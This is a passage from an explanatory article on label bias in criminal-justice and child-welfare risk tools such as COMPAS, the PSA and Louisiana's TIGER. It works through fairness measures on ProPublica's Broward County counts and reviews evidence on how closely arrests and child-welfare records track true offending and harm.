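# Label bias in criminal-justice and child-welfare risk tools: when the recorded outcome reflects treatment rather than true risk

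## Risk tools and the records they learn from

Risk assessment tools in courts and child-protection agencies are formulas that use facts about a person or family to score the chance of a bad event, such as a defendant committing a crime before trial or a parent seriously hurting a child. Developers build these formulas from old cases by finding which facts tended to go with the bad event. But they have to rely on records of arrests, convictions, hotline reports and removals from home, because nobody has a register of crimes committed or children harmed. Each record exists because a police officer, neighbour, caseworker or judge did something, which leaves a gap between the event a tool should predict and the event developers trained it on. When that gap is wider for some people than for others, because of who they are, where they live or how officials treat them, the data have label bias.

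### In court

In 2014, police in Broward County, Florida, arrested 18-year-old Brisha Borden after she and a friend picked up a child's bicycle and scooter, worth $80 together, and dropped them when a woman ran after them. Borden was charged with burglary and petty theft. Most people who enter the county jail answer a questionnaire for COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe that converts the answers into scores from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that Northpointe labels 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high, and that the county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Borden had four juvenile misdemeanours on her record and received a score of 8, which put her in the high-risk category.

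Two years later, the journalists Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, checked public records and found no new charge against her. They wrote in a caption, "She did not reoffend." There is no reason to doubt that in her case, but developers and auditors of these tools make the same inference, from no new charge to no new crime, for thousands of cases at a time.

Other bail tools disclose more of the steps from data to decision. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) from about 750,000 cases, and Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it statewide, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by APPR, the organisation that helps courts adopt it. Court staff fill in nine factors, seven of which go into the score for a new arrest. Apart from the defendant's age, these seven are all official records: a pending charge, three kinds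 of earlier conviction, a missed hearing in the past two years, and an earlier sentence to incarceration. The points convert to a scale from 1 to 6. Each locality draws up a table in advance that matches scores to conditions of release, and the judge makes the decision.

APPR's *How the PSA Works* precisely defines the outcomes the scores predict. A "new criminal arrest" is any arrest during pretrial release, including one by citation or summons. A missed hearing counts as a "failure to appear" only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar. These definitions are easy to misstate. Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice*, a generally careful overview, describes the PSA as predicting whether a defendant "will be convicted" of a new crime, though convictions are much rarer than arrests.

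Virginia chose conviction as the outcome for its sentencing tool. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission (2008) followed 1,500 property and drug felons after their release, examined more than 200 factors, and counted anyone with a new felony conviction within three years as a recidivist. The aim was to move a quarter of the nonviolent felons bound for prison into other sanctions. In Wisconsin, judges may see COMPAS scores at sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), upheld a sentence that followed such a score. The Harvard Law Review's *Criminal Law Recent Case* (2017) explains that the court found no breach of due process, even though neither the trial judge nor the defendant knew how the software computed the score. However, the court required a written warning about the tool's dangers.

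Judges make the final decision in these examples, but in Louisiana a risk score alone can rule out parole. ProPublica and Verite News reported in 2025 that, under a law that took effect in August 2024, prisoners whom the state's TIGER formula rates as moderate or high risk cannot get a parole hearing. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had such a rating, though some would have been ineligible anyway. The formula uses factors that prisoners cannot change, such as age at first arrest, work history and past parole revocations, and its creators designed it to identify who needed counselling or classes. The Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) confirms that some people are ineligible because of their score. ProPublica later counted 185 people paroled in the governor's first two years, down from 858 in the previous two years. Other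 changes in the same law, such as a requirement that the board vote unanimously, account for some of that fall.

### At the hotline

Suppose a teacher calls a county's child-abuse hotline about a seven-year-old who comes to school hungry and bruised. The worker who takes the call must decide whether to screen the report in, which means sending an investigator, or close it. If the county has a risk tool, the tool searches the agency's records on the child and the adults in the home and returns a score. A high score counts in favour of investigating. After an investigation, the agency decides whether to substantiate the report, which means officially finding that maltreatment occurred. In the gravest cases, it asks a court to place the child in foster care. The agency records each of these steps, and developers use the records to train the next tool.

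How much information the software has about a family depends on the family's past dealings with officials. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020) covers 50 publications on such systems, 27 of them about systems in use. Thirty of the 50 used a child's traumatic experiences as a predictor, and 26 used the parents' needs and risky behaviour. Caseworkers record much of this during an investigation, so it is available for a new call only if the family has come to the agency's notice before.

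The review also sorted the papers by what they predict. Twenty-eight predict the risk of future maltreatment. Fifteen recommend a type of placement for a child already in care, five look for the characteristics of successful placements, and two match children with foster parents. The first group is the relevant one here. Saxena and colleagues write that its target, "risk of maltreatment", is poorly defined. They say that developers train these models on substantiated cases, and that substantiation is a subjective judgement that varies with state law, agency policy, funding and caseloads. They do not give separate counts for models that predict a new report or a removal, although both have served as targets. The tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, at first predicted both and later only removal.

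| Recorded outcome | What it stands in for | What must happen before it enters the data |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrest | A new offence | Police learn of an offence and arrest or cite this person |
| Reconviction | A new offence | Arrest, prosecution, and a guilty plea or verdict |
| Missed court date | Failure to return to court | The court notes the absence and, for the PSA, issues a warrant or the like |
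| Re-referral | New harm to a child | Someone calls the hotline about the child again |
| Substantiation | Harm to a child | The agency investigates and finds maltreatment |
| Placement | Serious harm or danger | The agency seeks the child's removal, usually with a court's approval |

### Notation and measures

X is the set of features that go into the tool, such as age and prior convictions. A is the group a person belongs to, such as a racial group. Y* is the true outcome, equal to 1 if the person commits a new offence or the child suffers serious harm, and 0 otherwise. Y is the recorded outcome, equal to 1 if the arrest, report or removal appears in the data, and 0 otherwise. S is the tool's score. Developers who train on records estimate P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of a record given the features, but the judge or hotline worker wants P(Y* = 1 | X), the probability of the true outcome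 given those features.

Most audits compare S with Y in two or more groups. The usual measures can be defined using ProPublica's counts for Broward County. In these counts, "flagged" means a COMPAS score of 5 or more, and Y is a new arrest within two years.

| | Black defendants, not flagged | Black defendants, flagged | White defendants, not flagged | White defendants, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
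| No rearrest (Y = 0) | 990 | 805 | 1,139 | 349 |
| Rearrest (Y = 1) | 532 | 1,369 | 461 | 505 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flagged. It is 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool did not flag. It is 28% for Black defendants (532 of 1,901) and 48% for white defendants (461 of 966). Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome. It is 63% for Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59% for white defendants (505 of 854).

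Calibration extends PPV to every level of the score. People with the same score should have the same outcome rate whatever their group, so that P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) does not depend on a. The table has only two levels, and the two groups' rates are close but not equal at each, at 63% and 59% for flagged people and 35% and 29% for unflagged people. A tool can be calibrated across one grouping but not another. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) found that Broward County women with a COMPAS score of 7 had a recidivism rate below 50%, while men with the same score had a rate above 60%.

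The last measure, AUC, does not depend on a cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, with a tie counting as half. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. The AUC is about 0.64 for both races when calculated from the two coarse levels in the table.

### The COMPAS dispute

Angwin and colleagues based their charge of racial bias largely on error rates. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged, and among people with a new arrest, white defendants were far more likely to have gone unflagged. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how such differences can lead to unequal penalties. Under a simple rule that gives flagged people one penalty and everyone else a lower one, the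 average gap in penalties between groups among people who do not reoffend equals the difference in false positive rates times the difference between the two penalties. If a flag added a year, the figures above imply that Black defendants without a rearrest would receive penalties about two and a half months longer on average than their white counterparts.

Northpointe replied that this was the wrong comparison. Flagged defendants were rearrested at nearly the same rate in both groups, 63% and 59%, and other researchers found that the scores were calibrated by race. Calibration is useful in practice because if a score of 7 meant a different risk for Black defendants than for white defendants, a judge would have reason to interpret the same score differently by race.

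Both sides had their arithmetic broadly right, and Chouldechova showed why they could. Write p for the share of a group with the outcome, its base rate. Out of N people, pN have the outcome and the tool correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

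In the Broward data, the rearrest rate p is 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV is 60% and FNR is 35% in both groups, the equation gives false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 28% for white defendants. The tool could lower the Black false positive rate to the white one while keeping PPV equal, but Chouldechova calculated that it would then miss about 70% of the Black defendants who are later rearrested.

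Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version that needs no cutoff. Suppose that in every group the average score is u for people without the outcome and v for people with it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate p, so (1 − p)u + pv = p, or (1 − p)u = p(1 − v). For two different values of p this can hold only if u = 0 and v = 1, which is perfect prediction. Any imperfect score, whether from software or a judge, must therefore fail one of the tests when base rates differ. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that unequal error rates are poor evidence of discrimination, since accurate scores produce them too. They also consider calibration weak evidence of fairness, because a bank could score applicants by neighbourhood alone, refuse creditworthy people in poor districts, and still have calibrated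 scores.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in how ProPublica built its two-year sample. The error raised the overall recidivism rate from a corrected 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

Correcting the sample leaves in place a larger assumption that both sides shared, that rearrest measures reoffending. ProPublica defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years and took its benchmark from Northpointe's own guide. Kleinberg and colleagues also describe recidivism as "future arrest" and treat whether a person was rearrested as the correct answer. Every p, PPV and error rate in the dispute therefore describes rearrest (Y). Chouldechova notes at the end of her paper that the outcome of interest is reoffending, which nobody observed, and that audits of this kind may mislead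 if police catch offenders at different rates in different groups. The base rates of 51% and 39% could reflect a real difference in offending, equal offending with unequal chances of arrest, or some mixture, and the table cannot show which.

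## What label bias is and what it is not

### Two conditions

Label bias requires a gap between records and events that varies systematically with the person, the place or the official who handles the case. Police miss some offences everywhere, and those misses alone do not bias arrest data.

Suppose courts release 1,000 people in each of two neighbourhoods, North and South, and 400 in each commit a new offence. In one scenario, every offender has a 50% chance of arrest. In another, police patrol North more heavily, so the chance is 60% in North and 40% in South.

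| Scenario | Neighbourhood | Reoffend (Y* = 1) | Detection rate | Rearrested (Y = 1) | Hidden recidivists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random misses | North | 400 | 50% | 200 | 200 |
| Random misses | South | 400 | 50% | 200 | 200 |
| Systematic misses | North | 400 | 60% | 240 | 160 |
| Systematic misses | South | 400 | 40% | 160 | 240 |

Random misses halve the recorded reoffending rate in both neighbourhoods, but the comparison between them stays accurate. Systematic misses make North's recorded rate one and a half times South's (24% against 16%), although the true rates are equal. More data would make these recorded rates more precise but would not remove the false gap between them.

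*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) draws the same contrast with body height. Repeated readings from an accurate ruler scatter around a person's true height, so their average comes close to it. On dating websites, men exaggerate their height more often than women do, and by more, and averaging thousands of profiles does not remove the exaggeration.

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, took census data on who earns more than $50,000 and simulated a "true" outcome on which women did as well as men. They then added training cases to a model using a method meant to improve fairness. The model's accuracy gap between men and women shrank when measured on the recorded incomes but grew when measured on the simulated outcome. Because the researchers simulated the true outcome, the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it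 does.

The same paper gives a formal definition. A label is biased if, for some group a,

P(Y = Y* | A = a) ≠ P(Y = Y* | A ≠ a),

meaning that the record is right more often for one group than for everyone else. This has an awkward consequence. Suppose 20% of one group and 40% of another offend, and police catch half the offenders in each. The records are then right for 90% of the first group and 80% of the second, so the formula counts this as label bias even though every offender had the same chance of arrest.

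A later definition by the same researchers, in *Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2025), avoids the problem by making the chance of a wrong label depend on the person's group as well as on the true outcome. Testing for label bias then means comparing the detection rate, P(Y = 1 | Y* = 1, A = a), and the rate of false records, P(Y = 1 | Y* = 0, A = a), across groups. This test is better because a difference in offending alone cannot trigger it. Li and colleagues add that many methods for finding mislabelled data assume that errors depend only on the true outcome, which rules out label bias.

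Researchers use several names for label bias. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, call it target variable bias, and note that statisticians and epidemiologists call it differential outcome misclassification. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, use "target variable bias" more broadly, for five problems that include errors in the recorded outcome. Some researchers also use "label bias" more loosely. Corbett-Davies and Goel apply it to any outcome that researchers observe imperfectly, which would include the coin-toss scenario, as do Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*.

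### Where the errors come from

Some events are never recorded, such as offences by people who reoffend without being arrested, or injuries to a child whom nobody reports. How many go unrecorded can depend as much on the place as on the person. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research that estimated speeding from mobile phone movements and found that ticketing still differed between neighbourhoods after accounting for how much people sped. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) considers a tool trained on rearrests in two cities where offences lead to arrest at different rates. The tool would tend to underestimate reoffending among the kinds of people who are more common in the city with the lower rate.

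Other records describe offences that did not happen, as when police arrest the wrong person. If officers in North also wrongly arrested 5% of the 600 people who committed no offence, they would add 30 false rearrests, raising the recorded total from 240 to 270. Fogliato and colleagues assume there are no false arrests to keep their mathematics simple, and acknowledge that this assumption is implausible. Jacobs and Wallach criticise the use of rearrest to define recidivism in COMPAS because it counts false arrests and misses crimes that don't lead to arrest.

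Removing a child from home is an official decision. The record of it may be accurate, but the amount of danger it takes for an agency to request removal and a judge to approve it can vary. Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, studied an agency in the American Midwest where a case can end with the child's return to the parents, foster care, care by relatives or adoption. They read the ending as a sign of whether caseworkers and courts consider the child safe at home. The caseworkers also write the notes and complete the assessments that support their recommendation. A model trained on such an outcome predicts what officials will do, and its predictions about the children can be only as accurate as the officials' judgments. Arrests also depend partly on official discretion, because an officer can often give a warning instead.

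Li and colleagues sort the causes differently in their 2022 paper. A *construct gap* arises when the label differs from the outcome of interest. Their main example is a health-care tool that predicted patients' costs as a proxy for their medical needs. Black patients had cost less than equally sick white patients, so the tool underestimated their needs. *Label measurement bias* arises when the label is the right one but the instrument measures it less accurately for some groups. Pulse oximeters, for instance, miss low blood oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. *Human labeling bias* comes from the people who assign the labels. Rearrest has a construct gap. Human labeling bias is the main worry when a caseworker decides whether to substantiate a report, because the caseworker is trying to judge maltreatment itself. The categories can overlap, and a child's removal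 from the home can involve both of these problems.

### Problems that look similar

Guerdan and colleagues describe a thought experiment, the Oracle Test, that helps separate label bias from other faults. They imagine a tool that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly, then ask what would still be wrong with it. A perfect forecast of rearrest would still rank North's residents above South's, because the fault is in what the developers chose to predict.

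Real differences between groups are not label bias. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that women are typically less likely than men with similar criminal histories to commit a violent crime in future, so a tool that gives men higher scores for this reason reflects a true difference. They also argue that past discrimination may have helped cause a racial difference in offending, but that this does not make an estimate of the difference inaccurate. Someone can object to the cause, or to how courts use the estimate, without claiming that the labels are wrong.

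Errors in a tool's inputs are a separate problem, which Corbett-Davies and Goel call feature bias. If a Black and a white defendant have made the same number of drug sales but police arrested the Black defendant for more of them, a tool that counts past drug arrests will wrongly rate him as the higher risk. When the outcome data are accurate, developers can fix this by adding race to the model or fitting a model for each group, so that a drug arrest counts for less in the group that police arrest more readily for drug sales. This fix fails if the outcome has the same bias as the input, because developers then have no accurate outcome data to correct against.

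Two other problems can occur alongside label bias, and in child welfare they often do. The first is selective labels, where the outcome is missing rather than wrong. A defendant who stays in jail until trial has no chance to be rearrested on release, so his case has no recorded outcome. The second is that an intervention can change the outcome. If an agency sends a nurse to a struggling family and the child stays safe, "no harm" is a correct record, although harm might have followed without the nurse.

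A tool can also fail because its developers studied the wrong population. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite the Ohio Risk Assessment System, which developers built using data on 452 Ohio defendants and courts across the country later used. Even if all 452 recorded outcomes were correct, the tool could still mislead a judge in another state.

### Hard cases

A county official planning a new jail wants to know how many people the police will bring in next year. If police make arrests more readily in North than in South, a good forecast should reflect that, because those arrests will still fill cells. Arrest is the planner's true outcome, so Y and Y* are the same and there is no label bias. If a judge uses the same forecast to decide whom to release, there is label bias, even though the data are the same. Li and colleagues stress that nobody can find label bias from the data alone, because it depends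 on which outcome someone wants to predict. Lenders are often in the planner's position, because they want to predict failure to pay and their books record it.

A judge who detains people to protect the public is trying to prevent crimes. Courts might still try to take the planner's view, and Fogliato and colleagues allow that arrests may be of interest in their own right, but they also observe that a crime harms society whether or not it leads to an arrest. The PSA's developers openly call their outcome a "new criminal arrest", which helps a judge interpret the score, but the score still predicts arrests rather than crimes. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) accepts that using rearrest may be inevitable and concludes that courts need to recognise when substituting it for reoffending introduces bias.

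Two girls suffer the same neglect. One has an aunt who takes her in before the agency goes to court, and the other goes into foster care. The agency records a placement only for the second girl. If the true outcome is neglect, the first girl's label is wrong. If the county wants to forecast its need for foster homes, both labels are right. If the true outcome is future harm, it is less clear, because the aunt may have made the first girl safer. A single wrong label is only an error. Such errors become label bias if children in some groups, such as children of recent immigrants, are less likely to have relatives nearby, so that the same neglect leads to foster care more often for them. At the agency that Moon and colleagues studied, care by relatives is recorded as a separate outcome, so a developer would have to decide whether to count it as a placement.

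In a third case, a defendant misses his hearing because he missed a bus. The court correctly records his absence, and a judge later takes the entry as a sign that he is likely to flee. In *Defining Flight Risk*, Gouldin objects that the law puts very different kinds of behaviour into the single category of nonappearance. Judges and lawyers talk about "flight risk", Gouldin writes, but statutes and risk tools define it as the much broader risk of missing a future court date. *Failures to Appear*, a web page that draws on Gouldin's article, reports 2009 data in which 83% of released felony defendants came to every hearing and 97% came to court within a year. By those figures, about four in five of those who missed a date came back within the year.

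The missed-bus record is accurate, so whether it is biased depends on its use. Missed court dates are the right label for a court deciding whom to send text-message reminders, because it wants to predict missed dates of any kind. If a court wants to predict flight, the label counts too many people, and probably more in some groups than in others. Prison Policy Initiative's *High stakes mistakes* says that poorer defendants are more likely to miss court because they lack childcare or transport or cannot take time off work. If so, a tool trained on missed dates will overstate flight risk most for the poor. Missing a bus may be a less typical cause than the example suggests, though. *What Predicts Failure to Appear for Court Hearings?* reviews studies in which reminders helped but transport subsidies did not reduce missed hearings by much.

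Officials also affect this label. The PSA counts an absence only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar, so two people who miss court because they missed the same bus can get different labels if one has a stricter judge. R Street Institute's *Addressing Court No-Shows Effectively* adds that some courts count missed dates per case, some per defendant and some per occurrence, which makes their rates hard to compare.

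### Construct validity

Jacobs and Wallach treat problems like these as failures of measurement and describe them in terms from the social sciences. A *construct* is something that nobody can observe directly, such as the risk of recidivism or a teacher's effectiveness. To *operationalise* a construct is to choose something observable to stand in for it. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the measurements capture the construct. They insist that validity is always a matter of degree and that people have to argue for it with several kinds of evidence.

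They list seven kinds of evidence. *Face validity* is only about whether the measurements look plausible, and COMPAS scores probably do. *Content validity* concerns whether the operationalisation covers the construct fully and includes nothing else. They think arrest data can never fully capture crime. *Discriminant validity* concerns whether the measurements are picking up some other construct, as they plainly are in North and South, where the recorded rates differ only because patrols do. The other four are agreement with other measures of the same construct (*convergent validity*), the ability to predict related things outside the model (*predictive validity*), support for known hypotheses (*hypothesis validity*) and the consequences of using the measurements (*consequential validity*).

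Two measures can agree because they share the same flaw. COMPAS scores would probably correlate with those of other risk tools, but Jacobs and Wallach warn that this would be falsely reassuring if the other tools also use arrests. When measures disagree, it can be unclear which one is at fault. Moon and colleagues tested whether scores from two common family assessments could predict which children would return to their parents. Their best model using only such scores was right 86.4% of the time, but it identified just 16.7% of the cases in which the child did not go home. High accuracy was easy to reach because most children did go home. The researchers conclude that the scores are largely irrelevant to how cases end, which is a fair description, though the model's data set had only 145 cases. The scores may be poor measures of danger, or the officials' decisions may depend on other things.

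### Whether there is a true risk

Label bias assumes a true outcome that the record can get wrong. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* makes this assumption explicit. Its mathematical model starts with "underlying, unknown, and unbiased labels" and supposes that someone who means to be accurate but is biased against certain groups then overwrites them. The assumption is reasonable for a broken arm or a burglary, since each is a fact whether or not anyone reports it.

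Neglect is a harder case. Suppose a mother leaves her nine-year-old alone for an afternoon. The law may require "adequate" supervision, but somebody has to decide whether hers was adequate, and agencies in two counties could decide differently without either getting the facts wrong. On one view, the institution's decisions define what counts as neglect, so there is no earlier fact for it to misrecord. Jacobs and Wallach lend this view some support. They quote the historian Ken Alder's remark that measures "create society" as well as being created by it, and they warn that a measurement's assumptions spread once people treat it as the truth. Moon and colleagues cite earlier research that found the child-welfare system itself causes some of the risk, through shortages of good foster homes and experienced caseworkers.

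Corbett-Davies and Goel define a person's true risk as the probability of the outcome given the features that the decision-maker can see. A defendant's true risk therefore changes when the judge learns another fact, so no defendant has a single true risk independent of what the judge knows. The idea of label bias still holds under this definition because it concerns events. In North, 400 people reoffended and police arrested 240 of them, whichever features a developer picks.

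The argument that institutions create the category is stronger, but a category defined by an institution can still apply to cases the institution misses. Law defines drug dealing, for example, and a sale still takes place when the police miss it. Neglect differs because its standard is vague. Some children are plainly neglected and others plainly are not, but for those in between there may be no answer until somebody makes the standard more precise. Jacobs and Wallach advise developers working with a contested construct to state which meaning they are measuring, without waiting for everyone to agree on one. A developer who does this for neglect can then ask whether the records depart from that meaning more for some families than for others.

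Even someone who defines neglect as whatever the agency finds can object when the agency treats like cases differently. If two mothers leave nine-year-olds alone in the same circumstances and the agency makes a finding against only the poorer one, it has applied its standard unequally. If that happens regularly, the records will overstate the difference between poor and better-off families. This complaint is narrower than one of label bias in the full sense, because the inconsistency alone does not show which mother the agency judged wrongly.

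## How far arrests track offending

Police learn about some crimes from victims and witnesses, and discover others by going out and looking. *Differential Enforcement and the Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Ashurst and colleagues, 2022) starts from this distinction in its work on arrest data. Unlike most burglary victims, people taking part in a drug sale don't want the police to know about it, so the number of drug arrests depends heavily on where officers look and how hard.

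### Drugs and petty offences

To calculate a detection rate, researchers need a count of offences that does not come from the police. Zilka and colleagues used the National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how often drug offences and drunk driving led to arrest for people of each sex, race and age band. The estimated rate for Black men over 30 was about 2.5 times the rate for white men of the same age, a larger gap than the factor of 1.5 in the invented example of North and South.

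The estimate depends on people telling the truth about illegal conduct. It would be too high if Black respondents concealed more of their drug use than white respondents did. It also counts a joint smoked on a street corner the same as one smoked in a back garden, though an officer is far more likely to see the first. Differences in where people use drugs could explain part of the gap without any prejudice among officers, but they would not make arrests a better measure of who uses drugs.

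Detection rates can also change while conduct stays the same. In the Harvard Gazette's *New factor in predicting who becomes criminal* (2026), the sociologist Robert Sampson reports that between 1995 and 2021 arrests in Chicago fell by 70% for drugs and by more than 90% for public disorder, while drug use remained flat. If so, a drug user's chance of arrest in 2021 was less than a third of its 1995 level. In an essay for Vital City, Sampson gives a larger fall in drug arrests, 90% by 2020. On either figure, anyone using arrests to measure drug use in Chicago would have wrongly concluded that it had fallen sharply.

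National surveys suggest that arrests tracked offending less closely in the early 2000s than around 1980. *The Great Decoupling* (Weaver, Papachristos and Zanger-Tishler, 2019) compared 5,837 Americans who were 18 to 23 years old in 1980 with 8,683 who were that age in 2002. Both groups had answered questions about their own offending and their contact with the police. In the older group, 52% reported at least one offence and 10% reported an arrest. In the younger group, 15% reported an offence and 25% reported an arrest. Among people who reported an arrest, the share who reported no offending rose from 18% to 70%.

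These numbers probably overstate how many innocent people the police arrested. The counts of offences leave out drug use, so a young man arrested for possession could appear to have committed no crime. In a Jotwell review, the law professor Jonathan Simon also wishes the researchers had considered the fall in crime during the 1990s, since officers making the same kinds of stops would have found fewer real crimes.

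The racial comparison is harder to dismiss as an artefact. Black and white respondents in the older group reported similar offending and similar arrests. In the younger group, Black men who reported no offences were 31.5% more likely to have been arrested than white respondents who reported none. According to Simon's review, the chance of arrest among people in the middle of the scale of self-reported offending was about 25% for both races in the older group, but about 80% for Black respondents and 60% for white respondents in the younger group. Simon finds the equality in the older group remarkable and is not sure he believes it. Because both races answered the same questions, the later gap could be an artefact only if one race had become less candid than the other.

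### Speeding

Survey answers depend on what people will admit, but researchers can now measure speeding directly. Older work on traffic stops shows why that helps. For *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops*, Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) collected records of more than 60 million stops by state patrols in 20 states. Patrols stopped Black drivers more often than their share of the driving-age population would suggest, and Hispanic drivers less often. After a stop, officers were more likely to ticket, search or arrest Black and Hispanic drivers than white drivers of the same age and sex in similar places and at similar times. The researchers could not rule out differences in driving as an explanation, because police data omit speeding drivers whom no officer stops.

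Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data*, got around this with location data from 270,000 drivers on about 25 million trips in ten American cities. For each police beat, meaning the area that a patrol covers, they calculated the share of driving time that people spent at least 15 km/h (about 9 mph) over the limit. That share had almost no correlation with the proportion of residents who were not white (r = 0.04). The researchers then compared the speeding they had measured with nearly 800,000 police stops for speeding. In simplified form, their model was

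expected stops = driving time × exp(βr + γd + c),

where r is the non-white share of the beat's residents, d is the amount of speeding there, and c allows for the city and year. If police stopped drivers purely in proportion to speeding, β would be zero. Averaged over the ten cities it was 0.34, only just distinguishable from zero. A beat where 75% of residents are not white would therefore have exp(0.34 × 0.5), or about 1.2, times as many speeding stops as a beat where 25% are not white, for the same driving.

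Results differed widely between cities. In Mesa, Arizona, β was 2.16, which implies nearly three times as many stops in the less white of those two beats. In Houston it was −1.18, which implies about 45% fewer, although that result disappeared when the researchers used a different statistical model. They attribute the variation partly to how narrowly police concentrate their efforts. In every city, areas with 10% of the population had more than half of the speeding stops, so choosing to watch one road instead of another can change the racial make-up of the drivers police stop.

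Cai and colleagues compared neighbourhoods and did not know the race of individual drivers in the location data. Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding*, had data on 222,838 individual drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida. They calculated each driver's speed from phone locations recorded ten seconds apart, and matched police stops to trips using licence numbers and times. They identified race from voter records and a model that predicted it from names, profile photographs and home locations. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33% more likely to get a speeding ticket than white drivers travelling at the same speed, and paid 23 to 34% more in fines. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025), the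 groups did not discernibly differ in how they drove.

Phone data also avoid a problem with the speeds officers write on tickets. According to EconoFact, Florida's fine rises by about $75 once a driver is 10 mph over the limit, and officers regularly write down a lower speed to spare drivers the increase. Minority drivers are more likely to meet officers who never do this for anyone. A researcher who relied on the written speeds would therefore treat some drivers as equally fast when they were not.

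Aggarwal and colleagues found no evidence that accident rates or repeat speeding explain the gap in tickets, and take this to suggest animus against minorities. Ruling out two explanations does not establish a motive, but label bias does not depend on motive. A bigger concern is that the findings may not hold outside Florida or for people who do not drive for Lyft, as the Becker Friedman Institute cautions in its summary of the research.

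Courts do not use risk tools to forecast speeding tickets, but traffic stops can lead to other records. Cai and colleagues point out that a stop may turn up an expired licence, a small quantity of drugs or a missed court date. If police stop one driver more often than another who drives the same way, they have more chances to arrest the first driver for something else.

### Two generations in Chicago

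Sampson and his co-authors have also tested what happens to a prediction model when arrest rates shift. *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) used a long-running study of 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. The researchers trained models on participants born between 1979 and 1988 to predict who would be arrested between 17 and 24. A simple model used facts such as sex, race, self-control and family poverty, and a fuller one used 35 features. Both were well calibrated for people born in those years.

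Both models overpredicted the chance of arrest when the researchers applied them to people born in the mid-1990s, the simple model by about 89% and the fuller one by about 56%. The overprediction appeared among Black, Latino and white participants, and adding arrests at age 17 or 18 as a predictor reduced it but did not eliminate it. The older generation's models also ranked individuals differently from models trained on the younger generation. On average, only 53% of the young people whom the older generation's models put in the riskiest quarter were also in the riskiest quarter under the younger generation's models.

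Differences in upbringing do not seem to be the reason. Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021), in *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, sorted the same participants by their pattern of arrests over time. About 88% of the younger generation had almost no arrests, compared with 74% of the older one. The difference was larger after adjusting for self-control, family welfare receipt, sex, race and immigrant background.

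Policing explains only part of this fall in arrests. Crime also fell steeply over the period, and Montana and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the same data in which changes in behaviour and in enforcement contributed about equally to the difference in arrests. When Montana and colleagues left out drug arrests, where officers have the most discretion, their results barely changed. So perhaps half of the fall in arrests reflects less crime. The rest is label bias by year of birth, because a man born in 1995 would be less likely to have an arrest on his record than an older neighbour who had behaved in the same way.

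### The case for violent arrests

Many researchers accept that drug and traffic records are distorted but think violent arrests are much more reliable. In *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, a study of the Post Conviction Risk Assessment tool, Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016) described violent arrests as "the most unbiased criterion" available. Beck and Blumstein (2018), in a paper on racial disparities in state prisons, concluded that such arrests could be an almost racially unbiased proxy for involvement in crime. If they are right, developers could avoid much of the racial bias in labels by training tools on violent arrests alone.

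*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* identifies three pieces of evidence for the view that arrests for violent crime track offending. In surveys, victims of violence describe offenders whose racial mix roughly matches that of the people police arrest for such crimes. Studies of violent offences known to the police have found that Black offenders are less likely than white offenders to be arrested, so police do not seem to be singling them out. And officers have less freedom to overlook a stabbing than cannabis possession.

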